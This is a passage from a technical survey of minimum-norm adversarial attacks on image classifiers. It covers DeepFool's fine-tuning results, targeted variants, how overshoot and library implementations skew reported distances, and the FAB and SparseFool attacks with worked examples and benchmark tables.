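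The 2015 results show that DeepFool came closer to the minimal perturbation than the two earlier methods, but not how close, since the true minimum for these networks is unknown. In later comparisons, stronger attacks found considerably smaller perturbations.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether training on DeepFool's perturbations could make networks more robust. They trained three versions of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the previous learning rate. One version trained only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and the third on clean images. The perturbed images stayed the same for all five epochs, whereas adversarial training normally recomputes them as the network changes.

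They then measured robustness with DeepFool. Training on DeepFool's perturbations increased ρ_adv by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for NIN, and much of the effect appeared after a single epoch. Training on the fast gradient sign method's perturbations sometimes reduced robustness. It also increased the test error on clean images for all four networks:

| Network | Before | After DeepFool | After fast gradient sign |
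|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The networks that continued training on clean images had exactly the same errors as before, so the small improvements after training on DeepFool images don't seem to come from the additional epochs alone.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign method did harm because its perturbations were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 or 3 before fine-tuning. The enlarged perturbations reduced the robustness of the fine-tuned network. Their explanation for MNIST is that a large enough change actually turns one digit into another, so the network trains on images with wrong labels. As an example, they show a 1 that comes to look like a 7. This explanation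 is plausible for LeNet on MNIST, where DeepFool's average perturbation is already a fifth of the image's length and that of the fast gradient sign method is as long as the image. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where a change of 12% is unlikely to alter what a photograph shows. They attribute the higher test errors more generally to heavily perturbed images being unlike anything in the test set.

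Goodfellow and colleagues had reported the opposite effect on accuracy. Training with the fast gradient sign method reduced their MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss used in that earlier experiment, which included both clean and perturbed images from the start of training.

The gains in robustness are harder to interpret, because DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the result. Its distances are only upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary. If the average rises by 50%, the boundary may have moved away from the images, or DeepFool may have become worse at finding the nearest part of it. DeepFool would become worse if fine-tuning masked the gradients or made the network less linear between the image and the boundary. An independent attack could have helped to distinguish the two explanations,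 such as the optimization method of Szegedy and colleagues, which was slow but had already produced results for all four networks before fine-tuning.

In one case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool's robustness measurements with those from a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method. They fine-tuned NIN on fast gradient sign perturbations, this time with a learning rate 90% lower, and tracked its robustness with both methods. DeepFool measured a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which the fast gradient sign method did not detect. The fast gradient sign method also exaggerated the later improvement. This is good evidence against measuring robustness with the weaker attack, but it doesn't test whether DeepFool's figures are accurate.

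### Aiming at a chosen class

DeepFool accepts any wrong label. An attacker may want a particular one, for example to make a face recognition system identify one person as another. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) says that DeepFool can't be used for this. However, *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a simple modification, which is to move towards the target class at every step instead of the nearest class. With target t, the step becomes

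r = |f′_t| w′_t / ‖w′_t‖²,

and the search continues until the label is t. Gajjar (2022), in *Generating Targeted Adversarial Attacks and Assessing their Effectiveness*, developed this idea under the name Targeted DeepFool and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A step towards the target needs only two gradients, one for the original class and one for the target, however many classes there are. But it ignores the other classes, so it can end in the region of one of them. Consider the logits f_A = 0, f_T = x − 2 and f_D = 2x − y − 3, with the image at (0, 0) and target T. The step leads to (2, 0), where T ties with A, but f_D is 1, so the label is D. The gap between T and A is now zero, so the formula gives no further step, and overshoot would push the image deeper into D's region. The nearest point at which T ties for the highest logit is (2, 1), at a distance of 2.24. Even for a linear classifier,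 a reliable targeted version would have to project onto the target's whole polyhedron, which requires the gradients of all classes.

Gajjar and three co-authors added a recursive version that restarts stuck searches from the altered image. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation*, kept the simple step, but their algorithm, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, continues until the target's softmax probability reaches a chosen minimum. When two classes are tied, neither can have a probability above 50%. To reach 95% against a single rival, the target's logit has to be ahead by log 19, or about 2.9. The algorithm can build this lead because its step uses the absolute value of the logit gap. Once the target is ahead of the original class, each further step moves the image in the same direction, which doubles the lead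 in a linear classifier.

Labib and colleagues gave each image a random target and required a confidence of 95% within 100 steps. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the attack succeeded for 97% of images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, in an average of 29 steps. It succeeded for 89% on a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, in an average of 67 steps. The average perturbation was 2.14% of the maximum possible ℓ2 distance for ResNet-50 and 11.27% for the Vision Transformer. These percentages aren't comparable with ρ_adv, whose denominator is the image's length.

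They describe the extra perturbation needed for high confidence as negligible, but in their ImageNet tests, requiring at least 90% confidence raised the average perturbation from 1.44% to 2.03%, an increase of about 40%. Without a minimum, the average confidence was 35%, and the attack still took 23 steps on average. Each step needs only two gradients, but the total of 46 is more than ordinary DeepFool needs with ten candidate classes and three steps, because a random target is usually much further away than the nearest class.

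The improvement over Gajjar's version is uncertain because Labib and colleagues took the earlier algorithm's figures from the published paper instead of running both algorithms on the same network. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same defence, they report a success rate of 94% and a perturbation of 6.91%, against 77% and 11% for the earlier algorithm. On MNIST they report 96% and 1.28%, against 97% and 2.28%. They also list Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack with a success rate of 100% on all three datasets but give no perturbation sizes for it, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the new algorithm finds smaller perturbations than that attack.

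## The overshoot parameter and the distance that gets reported

Studies that measure robustness with DeepFool report the length of the perturbation it returns, but part of that length comes from the algorithm itself. Overshoot adds a fixed percentage to get the image across the boundary. A step can also carry the image well past the boundary, making the perturbation longer than necessary in its direction. Software libraries handle these effects differently, so two studies can run DeepFool on the same network and publish different distances.

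### Why the search can stop short of the boundary

Suppose there are two classes and f, the difference between their logits, is convex, so its graph never lies below any of its tangent planes. DeepFool steps to a point where the tangent plane has height zero, so f is zero or positive there. If f was positive at the original image, the new point is still on the original side or exactly on the boundary, and the same holds after every later step. This happened on the ellipse example, with f(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4 and starting point (2, 1). Because f is convex, the region DeepFool needs to reach, where f is negative, is also convex.

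Even when the region is convex, whether DeepFool crosses the boundary depends on the logits as well as on the boundary's shape. The function log((x² + 4y²)/4) is zero on the same ellipse and negative inside it. At (2, 1) its value is 0.693 and its gradient is (0.5, 1), so DeepFool's first step has length 0.620 and ends at (1.723, 0.445), inside the ellipse. The step is too long because the linearization assumes a constant slope, while the function gets steeper on the way in.

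When the points converge to the boundary without crossing it, the factor 1 + η moves the image across. On the ellipse, it lengthens the perturbation from 0.566 to 0.577, and f at the new endpoint is about −0.06. The reported norm is then exactly 2% larger than the distance to the boundary in that direction, and dividing by 1.02 recovers that distance. The factor cancels when comparing two networks with the same η.

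Whether the reported distance includes the overshoot factor can matter when two attacks give similar results, as on the Network in Network model of 2015, where DeepFool's perturbations were only about 4% shorter than those of the older optimization method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't specify whether their averages include the factor. They describe lengthening the final perturbation in the text, but their algorithms return the sum of the steps without the factor.

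### Landing well past the boundary

From inside the ellipse, the same convexity instead carries the first step past the boundary. At (1, 0.5), f = 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and the gradient is (2, 4), whose squared length is 20. The first step is (2/20)(2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4), which leads to (1.2, 0.9). There f = 1.44 + 3.24 − 4 = 0.68. The sign has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step with a distance of 0.447. Overshoot raises this to 0.456, although the image had already crossed.

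A line search finds how much of this length is unnecessary. The points along the perturbation have the form (1 + t, 0.5 + 2t), and inserting them into the equation of the ellipse gives

17t² + 10t − 2 = 0,

with the positive solution t ≈ 0.158. The perturbation crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.353, so DeepFool's step was 27% too long. The nearest boundary point is (1.111, 0.832), at a distance of 0.350. The remaining difference of 0.003 arises because the perturbation points in a slightly wrong direction, an error that a line search can't correct.

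For a network there is no equation to solve for the crossing point, but bisection can find it. Each step tests the midpoint of the segment between the original image and the perturbed one, then keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten steps locate the boundary to within 0.1% of the perturbation's length, using ten forward passes and no gradients. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, which may not be the first.

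Dividing by 1.02 removes the overshoot, which is a fixed percentage, but can't correct over-perturbation, because its size varies from image to image. After a step of length s, the linearization error satisfies |f| ≤ (β/2)s², so with a gradient of norm at least ζ, the last step goes too far by at most about βs/(2ζ) as a fraction of its own length. Over-perturbation is therefore small for images close to a nearly flat boundary and grows with the distance and the curvature. It can thus differ between a standard network and a robust one, whose images lie further from the boundary, which affects comparisons of their reported distances.

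### How much of DeepFool's distance is unnecessary

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by a hundred different factors γ between 0 and 1 and recorded the fooling rate. The rate would collapse as soon as γ fell below 1 if the perturbations were minimal, and at about 0.98 if a 2% overshoot were their only excess. It fell sharply near 0.9, so many of the perturbations must have been roughly 10% too long in their own direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that this happens because DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, which may lie deep inside the other region.

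They also ran DeepFool and their own attack, SuperDeepFool, with a line search added at the end, on four CIFAR-10 networks. The three robust networks come from earlier work on adversarial training. The figures are ℓ2 distances.

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (WRN-28-10) | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Robust network 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
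| Robust network 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Robust network 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened DeepFool's distances by 15% to 19%. It changed SuperDeepFool's distances by at most 0.05 and those of four other minimum-norm attacks by at most 0.01. Two of those four, FAB and FMN, already end with such a search.

Even so, the line search closed only 30% to 72% of the gap between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool on networks, whereas it removed 97% of the error on the ellipse. Much of DeepFool's remaining excess distance must therefore come from perturbing in the wrong direction, which SuperDeepFool corrects. This can change which network looks more robust. DeepFool ranks robust network 2 above robust network 3, with or without the line search, but SuperDeepFool and the four other attacks all rank network 3 higher.

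The same paper gives two different median distances for DeepFool on a standard WRN-28-10: 0.26 in its main comparison of attacks and 0.19 in the line-search experiment. The four other attacks have identical figures in both places, so the difference probably comes from DeepFool's code or settings rather than from different weights or a different choice of average. The gap of 0.07 is more than twice the 0.03 reduction that the line search produced on the same network.

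### One algorithm in several versions

Published implementations of DeepFool differ in ways that could produce such discrepancies. The file *deepfool.py* appears to be an annotated copy of the PyTorch code released by DeepFool's inventors. Other versions are in CleverHans and in the security library MindArmour, for which Huawei wrote *DeepFool Attack* (2019). All three use η = 0.02 by default and stop after at most 50 iterations. The last column of the table gives the distance each would report on the ellipse, starting from (2, 1) and without pixel limits.

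| Version | Where η applies | Label check | Added constant | Pixel limits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 paper | Once, at the end | Before overshoot | None | None | 0.577 |
| *deepfool.py* | At every step | After overshoot | 0.0001 per step | None | 0.566 |
| CleverHans | Once, at the end | Before overshoot | 0.00001 on the logit gap | 0 to 1 by default | 0.577 |
| Huawei | At every step | After overshoot | 0.00000001 on the norm of the gradient difference | Only if the user sets them | 0.566 |

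From (1, 0.5), all four would report 0.456, because a single step crosses the boundary.

The difference from (2, 1) depends on when the code applies η. *deepfool.py* multiplies the running total by 1.02 after each step and computes the next step from the resulting point. Each new point is therefore xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1 + η)rᵢ, which overshoots the linearized boundary by 2% of the latest step. In a search with several steps, the last one is usually short, so 2% of it is negligible. On the ellipse, the third step is about 0.004 long. Applying η only once, at the end, adds 2% of the whole perturbation. The same η can inflate the reported distance by 2% in one library and by almost nothing in another. On a linear classifier, where one step is enough, both methods add 2%.

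The number of steps also depends on whether the label check includes overshoot. When it does, the search on the ellipse ends after three steps. CleverHans checks the label without overshoot and needs a fourth step, in which the small constant added to the logit gap changes the label. Both *deepfool.py* and CleverHans describe overshoot as a "termination criterion to prevent vanishing updates". This is accurate for *deepfool.py*, but the CleverHans loop never uses η, so only the constant can have this effect.

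The added constants have different units. The 0.0001 in *deepfool.py* is a distance in pixel space, about 0.05% of a typical perturbation of 0.19 on a standard CIFAR-10 network. The 0.00001 in CleverHans is a difference between logits, and it lengthens a step by 0.00001 divided by the norm of the gradient difference. This increase is normally tiny, but it would be 0.01 per step if the norm were 0.001. The constant in Huawei's code is in the denominator, where it prevents division by zero. It shortens each step by a negligible amount unless the gradient difference is almost zero.

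Clipping, which resets pixels outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, can change the distance much more. Consider an image (0, 0.2) with a linear logit gap of 2.5 and a gradient difference of (−3, 4). DeepFool's step is (−0.3, 0.4), with a length of 0.5, but the first pixel is already at zero and can't become darker. Only the second pixel can help, and it has to rise by 2.5/4 = 0.625. *deepfool.py* would report 0.51, including overshoot, for an image with a negative pixel value. A user who clipped that image afterwards would measure 0.408, but the label would no longer be wrong. CleverHans clips after every step and continues from the clipped image, so its search approaches 0.625 before the final overshoot. (FAB includes the pixel limits in the calculation of each step.)

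In Huawei's code, setting pixel limits also multiplies the perturbation by the width of the permitted range. This makes no difference with limits of 0 and 1, but with limits of 0 and 255 the first step is 255 times too long before clipping, because the gradients already refer to the same pixel scale. The ℓ∞ option also divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference twice, when it should divide only once. Multiplying all logits by ten would therefore make each step a tenth as long, although the classifier's labels and boundary would not change.

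Defaults can also make results incomparable. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* uses the same η and the same limit of 50 iterations, but it measures perturbations in ℓ∞ unless the user chooses another norm. It also returns an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it, which gives a distance of zero. *deepfool.py* and CleverHans start from the network's predicted label, right or wrong, and try to change it. For a network with a 5% error rate, counting the misclassified images as zeros lowers the mean distance by about 5% if those images would otherwise have average distances. They may lie closer to the boundary, which would make the effect smaller.

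### A refinement stage without further gradients

Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues (2025), in *Improved DeepFool*, proposed a refinement stage, postMin, to reduce over-perturbation after the main search has changed the label. It moves the image back by half the last step and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, postMin moves the image back by another quarter of the step. Otherwise, it moves the image forward by a quarter. The moves keep halving until they fall below a set limit.

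postMin bisects along the last step only and leaves any earlier steps unchanged. If DeepFool needed a single step, this is the same as a line search, and from inside the ellipse it would reduce the distance from 0.447 to 0.353. The printed algorithm returns the last point it tries, which may lie just short of the boundary, so an implementation should keep the last point that had a different label from the original input.

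Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested it on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, with two reduced versions of ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet's images are 64 × 64 pixels, and Mini-ImageNet keeps a subset of the classes at the original resolution. The table shows how much the refinement reduced plain DeepFool's perturbations, relative to the length of the image vector, and how it changed the runtime.

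| Network and images | Mean | Median | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | −23% | −37% | 129 to 339 ms |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | −2% | −6% | 314 to 597 ms |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | −31% | −59% | 148 to 260 ms |
| VGG-19, Mini-ImageNet | −19% | −44% | 712 to 1,290 ms |

Most of the added runtime seems avoidable. The limit was so low that postMin always ran 39 halvings, which locate the boundary to within about two trillionths of the last step. Single-precision numbers can't represent such small differences in pixel values. Ten halvings would achieve nearly the same reduction in about a quarter of the extra time.

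The absolute distances in these experiments are harder to accept. On Tiny ImageNet, the average relative perturbation is about 0.0013 for VGG-19, similar to the 2015 ImageNet results, but about 0.000006 for ResNet-50. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 pixel values and a Euclidean length of around 50 if they run from 0 to 1, so the ResNet-50 perturbations would have an average length of about 0.0003. At that size, the constant of 0.0001 per step in *deepfool.py* would no longer be negligible. Mikołajczyk and colleagues warn that this constant in the official code may make some steps too long. If their code included it, some of the distance postMin removed on ResNet-50 may have come from the constant. The ResNet-50 figure may also have a misprinted exponent. Neither possibility would explain the large reductions on VGG-19.

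Their other variants change the steps of the main search. Dividing each step by 1.3 makes DeepFool linearize more often on its way to the boundary. For ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, this reduced the mean perturbation by 13% and raised the average number of steps from 1.87 to 2.22. Adding 30% of the previous step to each new one (momentum) slightly reduced the number of steps but made the perturbations 13% longer. A variant based on Adam, a common optimizer for training networks, needed only 1.35 steps, but its perturbations were nearly five times as long as plain DeepFool's. Even after refinement, they were twice as long as plain DeepFool's unrefined ones. Moving faster towards the boundary thus required fewer gradients but gave a worse estimate of the distance to it.

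### Making distances comparable

A study can avoid most of these problems by running a line search on the complete perturbation and reporting the distance at which the label changes. That distance excludes the overshoot and the excess of the last step. Without a line search, readers need to know η, whether it was applied at every step or once at the end, and whether the reported norm includes it.

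The study should also state the norm, the pixel range and whether the perturbed images had to stay within that range. If they did, the label check and the distance measurement both have to use the clipped image. The study should name the implementation and its version, and report the number of candidate classes, the maximum number of iterations and any changes to the defaults.

The average needs a definition too. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues label the distances in their main comparison as medians but don't specify the statistic in their line-search table. A mean over all images depends on whether images the network misclassifies before the attack count as zeros and on how failed searches are counted. *deepfool.py* returns a perturbation after 50 iterations even if the label hasn't changed, so users have to check the label before including the perturbation's length in an average. If each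 failure counts as an infinite distance, the median is still finite as long as the fooling rate is above 50%, so the fooling rate should be reported with it.

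## FAB and SparseFool: respecting pixel limits and changing few pixels

DeepFool computes its steps as if pixels could take any value, although valid ones usually lie between 0 and 1. Its ℓ2 steps also alter nearly every pixel, so they don't show how few pixels would be enough to change the classification. Two later attacks keep DeepFool's linearization but change the projection. Croce and Hein designed FAB (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*) to find the smallest perturbation that keeps the image valid. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) designed *SparseFool* to change few pixels.

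### Projecting inside the pixel box

The valid images form an n-dimensional box. The box-constrained projection of an image x onto a hyperplane is the nearest point to x that lies both on the hyperplane and in the box. Let g be the logit gap that the step has to close and w the gradient difference. In ℓ2 the problem is then to

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to w·r = g and 0 ≤ x_j + r_j ≤ 1 for every pixel j.

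Without the box, the answer is r = tw with t = g/‖w‖². With the box, each pixel still moves by tw_j unless it reaches a limit first, in which case it stays there and the others have to move further. As t rises from zero, pixel j reaches its limit when t equals its remaining room divided by |w_j|. Between these values w·r grows linearly, so an algorithm can find t by sorting them and locating the interval in which w·r reaches g. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as n log n.

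For example, take x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), w = (2, 2, 1) and g = 0.9. DeepFool's step is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), but the first pixel can increase by only 0.1. Clipping the step closes only 0.7 of the 0.9 gap, so the label doesn't change. The box-constrained projection raises t from 0.1 to 0.14 and takes the step (0.1, 0.28, 0.14), which closes the whole gap. Its length is 0.329 instead of 0.3.

The same idea works for other norms. In ℓ∞, all pixels move by the same amount until they reach their limits. In ℓ1, the pixel with the steepest gradient moves first, and the next steepest moves only after the first reaches its limit. If the hyperplane doesn't pass through the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane.

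### How FAB searches

FAB picks the nearest linearized boundary at the current point xᵢ, as DeepFool does, and calculates two box-constrained projections onto it. Let u be the step from xᵢ to its projection, and v the step from the original image x₀ to its own. The projection of x₀ is the better target if the linearization is accurate there, but the linearization comes from xᵢ, which may be some distance away. FAB therefore mixes the two:

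α = min(‖u‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖), α_max),

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + (1 + η)u) + α(x₀ + (1 + η)v).

FAB then clips the result to the valid pixel range. Croce and Hein used η = 0.05 and α_max = 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the projection of the original image x₀ never has a weight above 10%. This small pull towards x₀ corrects the sideways drift that DeepFool's later steps leave in place.

The search continues after the label changes. FAB saves the new point if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then takes a backward step, which moves the point a tenth of the way back to x₀. The next round starts there with a new linearization. The backward step also keeps the mixing active, because u and therefore α would be zero exactly on the boundary.

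In the ellipse example, DeepFool estimated the distance to the boundary as 0.566, while the true distance was 0.558. With the settings above and no pixel limits, FAB first crosses the boundary in its second round. Its best perturbation, shortened until it just reaches the boundary, has length 0.561 after four rounds and 0.558 after ten.

That shortening is FAB's final search. Let h be the logit of the new label minus that of the original one, so that h is positive at the best point found, x_out, and negative at x₀. If h were linear along the segment between them, it would be zero at

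x* = x_out − (x_out − x₀) · h(x_out) / (h(x_out) − h(x₀)).

FAB evaluates the network at this point, uses it to replace the endpoint on the same side of the boundary, and repeats the calculation, for three rounds in total. The published formula has a plus sign in the denominator where there should be a minus, which must be a misprint. With h(x_out) = 1 and h(x₀) = −3, the correct formula moves a quarter of the way from x_out back to x₀, while the printed one moves away from x₀.

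Finally, FAB can restart from a random point whose distance from x₀ is half the size of the best perturbation found so far. A restart may reach a different part of the boundary that the backward steps alone probably would not.

### How much FAB improves on DeepFool

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on three networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. One had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training, one in ℓ∞ and one in ℓ2. FAB ran 100 rounds with up to 100 restarts. The table gives each attack's average perturbation size over the images on which it succeeded.

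| Network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | FAB, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FAB, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ training | 4.95 | 1.12 | 0.508 | 0.326 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 training | 3.10 | 2.24 | 0.249 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

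DeepFool's ℓ2 distances are about 30% longer than FAB's on CIFAR-10 and more than four times as long on the MNIST network with ℓ∞ training. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, DeepFool left that MNIST network with a robust accuracy of 91.6%. A single run of FAB reduced it to 15.6%, and 100 restarts reduced it to 0.2%. On the standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.2, the restarts lowered robust accuracy only from 42.4% to 41.8%.

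Croce and Hein tested the changes separately on the same MNIST network, in ℓ∞. Mixing in the original image's projection improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step in place, removing the mixing weakened the attack.

FAB wasn't always the strongest attack. On that network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.325, it reduced robust accuracy only to 81.3%, while DAA, a fixed-budget attack, reduced it to 64.2%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) was also slightly stronger than FAB in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on a reduced version of ImageNet. But one run of FAB gives the robust accuracy at every ε. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with ten restarts took about 20 minutes, while PGD with 100 restarts took nearly nine hours for five budgets.

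Like DeepFool, FAB gives the same result if all logits are multiplied by a constant. PGD on the usual training loss does not, because large logits make the gradient of the loss vanish. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original network.

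### FAB's role in AutoAttack

Like DeepFool, ordinary FAB needs the gradient of every logit in each round, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version. Each run moves towards the boundary between the correct class and one fixed target class, and AutoAttack tries the nine classes with the highest logits after the correct one. A run succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, even if it isn't the target. According to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the targeted version was nearly always stronger than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10 but weaker on MNIST.

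For 39 of the 49 defended models in that paper's evaluation, targeted FAB alone found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's inventors had reported. It was rarely the strongest of the four attacks, though on one CIFAR-10 model it reduced robust accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 29.7% for the better PGD version and 26.9% for all four attacks together. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard had AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

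The evaluation also shows that FAB is more vulnerable to gradient masking than Croce and Hein had suggested. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. FAB's insensitivity to the scale of the logits helps when gradients are too small, but presumably not when they point in the wrong direction. Croce and Hein also left FAB out of their tests of randomized defences, because its perturbed images lie so close to the boundary that a small random change in the network can restore the original label.

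Implementations of FAB can differ from the published method as much as those of DeepFool do. The version in Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, has no final search and runs ten rounds by default. It also discards perturbations larger than a limit, which defaults to 8/255 (about 0.03) in every norm. That limit is common for ℓ∞, but FAB's average ℓ2 distance on the standard CIFAR-10 network was 0.21. A user who selects ℓ2 and keeps the default limit would get most images back unchanged.

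### Why clipping breaks sparse attacks

Finding the smallest number of pixels that changes the label is an ℓ0 problem, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems in general. A common substitute is to minimize the ℓ1 norm. DeepFool's ℓ1 step changes one pixel, but it can push that pixel's value far outside the valid range. Modas and colleagues ran DeepFool in ℓ1 on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. It fooled the network on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the results to valid values reduced the fooling rate to 13%.

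A two-pixel example shows why. Let the image be (0.6, 0.5), the gradient difference (4, 3) and the gap 2. The ℓ2 step (0.32, 0.24) stays inside the box, but the ℓ1 step raises the first pixel by 0.5, to 1.1. Clipping that pixel to 1 closes only 1.6 of the gap, so the second pixel must rise by 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 to close the remaining 0.4. The perturbation (0.4, 0.133) reaches the boundary with an ℓ1 norm of 0.533.

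Clipping after every step would not solve the problem, because the first pixel would still be the steepest. DeepFool would raise it again at every step, clipping would undo the change, and the attack would make no progress. Modas and colleagues found that clipping inside the loop didn't help.

### SparseFool's two stages

SparseFool uses ordinary DeepFool to locate the boundary and then looks for a sparse way to reach it. Starting from an image with label a, it repeats these operations:

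1. Run ℓ2 DeepFool from the current point xᵢ to find a point x_B just across the boundary, with a new label b.
2. Compute w = ∇f_b(x_B) − ∇f_a(x_B), which is perpendicular to the boundary if x_B lies on it.
3. Find the smallest r in ℓ1 for which w·(xᵢ + r − x_B) = 0 and all pixels stay within their limits.
4. Stop if the label of xᵢ + r is no longer a. Otherwise continue from that point.

The third operation changes one coordinate at a time, as in the two-pixel example. It picks the entry of w with the largest absolute value, moves that pixel as far as necessary or as far as its limit allows, and then excludes it. This is optimal for a flat boundary because changing that pixel has more effect than changing any other remaining pixel by the same amount. The operation is also the ℓ1 version of FAB's projection, but FAB linearizes at its current point, while SparseFool linearizes at the boundary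 point that DeepFool found.

The solution often falls short of the real boundary, so SparseFool uses a parallel plane further from xᵢ, through the point xᵢ + λ(x_B − xᵢ) with λ ≥ 1. A larger λ changes the label in fewer rounds but alters more pixels.

The Torchattacks version of SparseFool uses λ = 3 by default. In every round, it solves the ℓ1 problem from the original image, whereas the published algorithm continues from the latest point. The two can therefore change different pixels when the search takes more than one round.

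### How many pixels and how much time

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA, which selects pixels by scoring their influence on the prediction, and with the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search. They increased the number of pixels the one-pixel attack could change until it succeeded. The table shows the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
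|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.28 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.73 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed 11 to 13 of the 1,024 pixels, while the one-pixel attack changed one or two. SparseFool was hundreds of times as fast, and Modas and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on only 100 images. The comparison with JSMA somewhat favors SparseFool, because JSMA had to target a random class while SparseFool could target the nearest one.

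SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image by changing an average of 0.21% of the pixels, or about 100 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. It took seven seconds per image. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum fooled the networks on 10% to 18% of images. On VGG-16, SparseFool changed 0.18% of the pixels, about five times as many as ℓ1 DeepFool changed without pixel limits.

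Modas and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that had undergone ℓ∞ adversarial training. The share of changed pixels rose from 1.27% to 2.44%. They call this a slight change, although it nearly doubles the number of changed pixels, from 13 to 25.

### What each method assumes about flatness

FAB needs the boundary to be roughly flat only near its current point. Its backward steps keep that point close to the boundary, and it linearizes again in every round, so moderate curvature adds rounds more than it reduces accuracy. Projecting the original image relies on the linearization over a longer distance, which is why FAB limits that projection's weight. The greater risk is that the search follows one part of the boundary while another lies closer to the image. That may explain why restarts helped so much on the MNIST network with ℓ∞ training.

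SparseFool relies on the boundary being flat over much longer distances than DeepFool does. Suppose all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image's gradient difference have the same size and the ℓ2 distance to a flat boundary is 0.2. Even if each entry could change by a full unit, a sparse perturbation would have to change 12 of them. Its ℓ2 length would be about 3.3, which is 17 times the length of DeepFool's perturbation. Modas and colleagues base their approach on measurements of low curvature near images, but they say the method needs several rounds because boundaries are only locally flat.

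An experiment in the SparseFool paper suggests that the linear approximation fails for large pixel changes. The experiment let each pixel value change by at most δ, on a scale of 0 to 255. If the boundary were flat, a larger δ should let the attack change fewer pixels, but the number hardly fell once δ exceeded about 25.

SparseFool also produced much larger ℓ1 perturbations than FAB. In Croce and Hein's tests on the standard CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ1 budget of 10, SparseFool reduced robust accuracy to 27.2%, while a single run of FAB reduced it to 4.7%. They used their own version of SparseFool, and the attack is mainly designed to be fast and change few pixels. Since both attacks solve the same ℓ1 problem on a plane, most of the difference probably comes from FAB's repeated linearization near the boundary and its continued search after the first success. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial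 Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, which introduced FMN, later reported smaller perturbations than existing attacks in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

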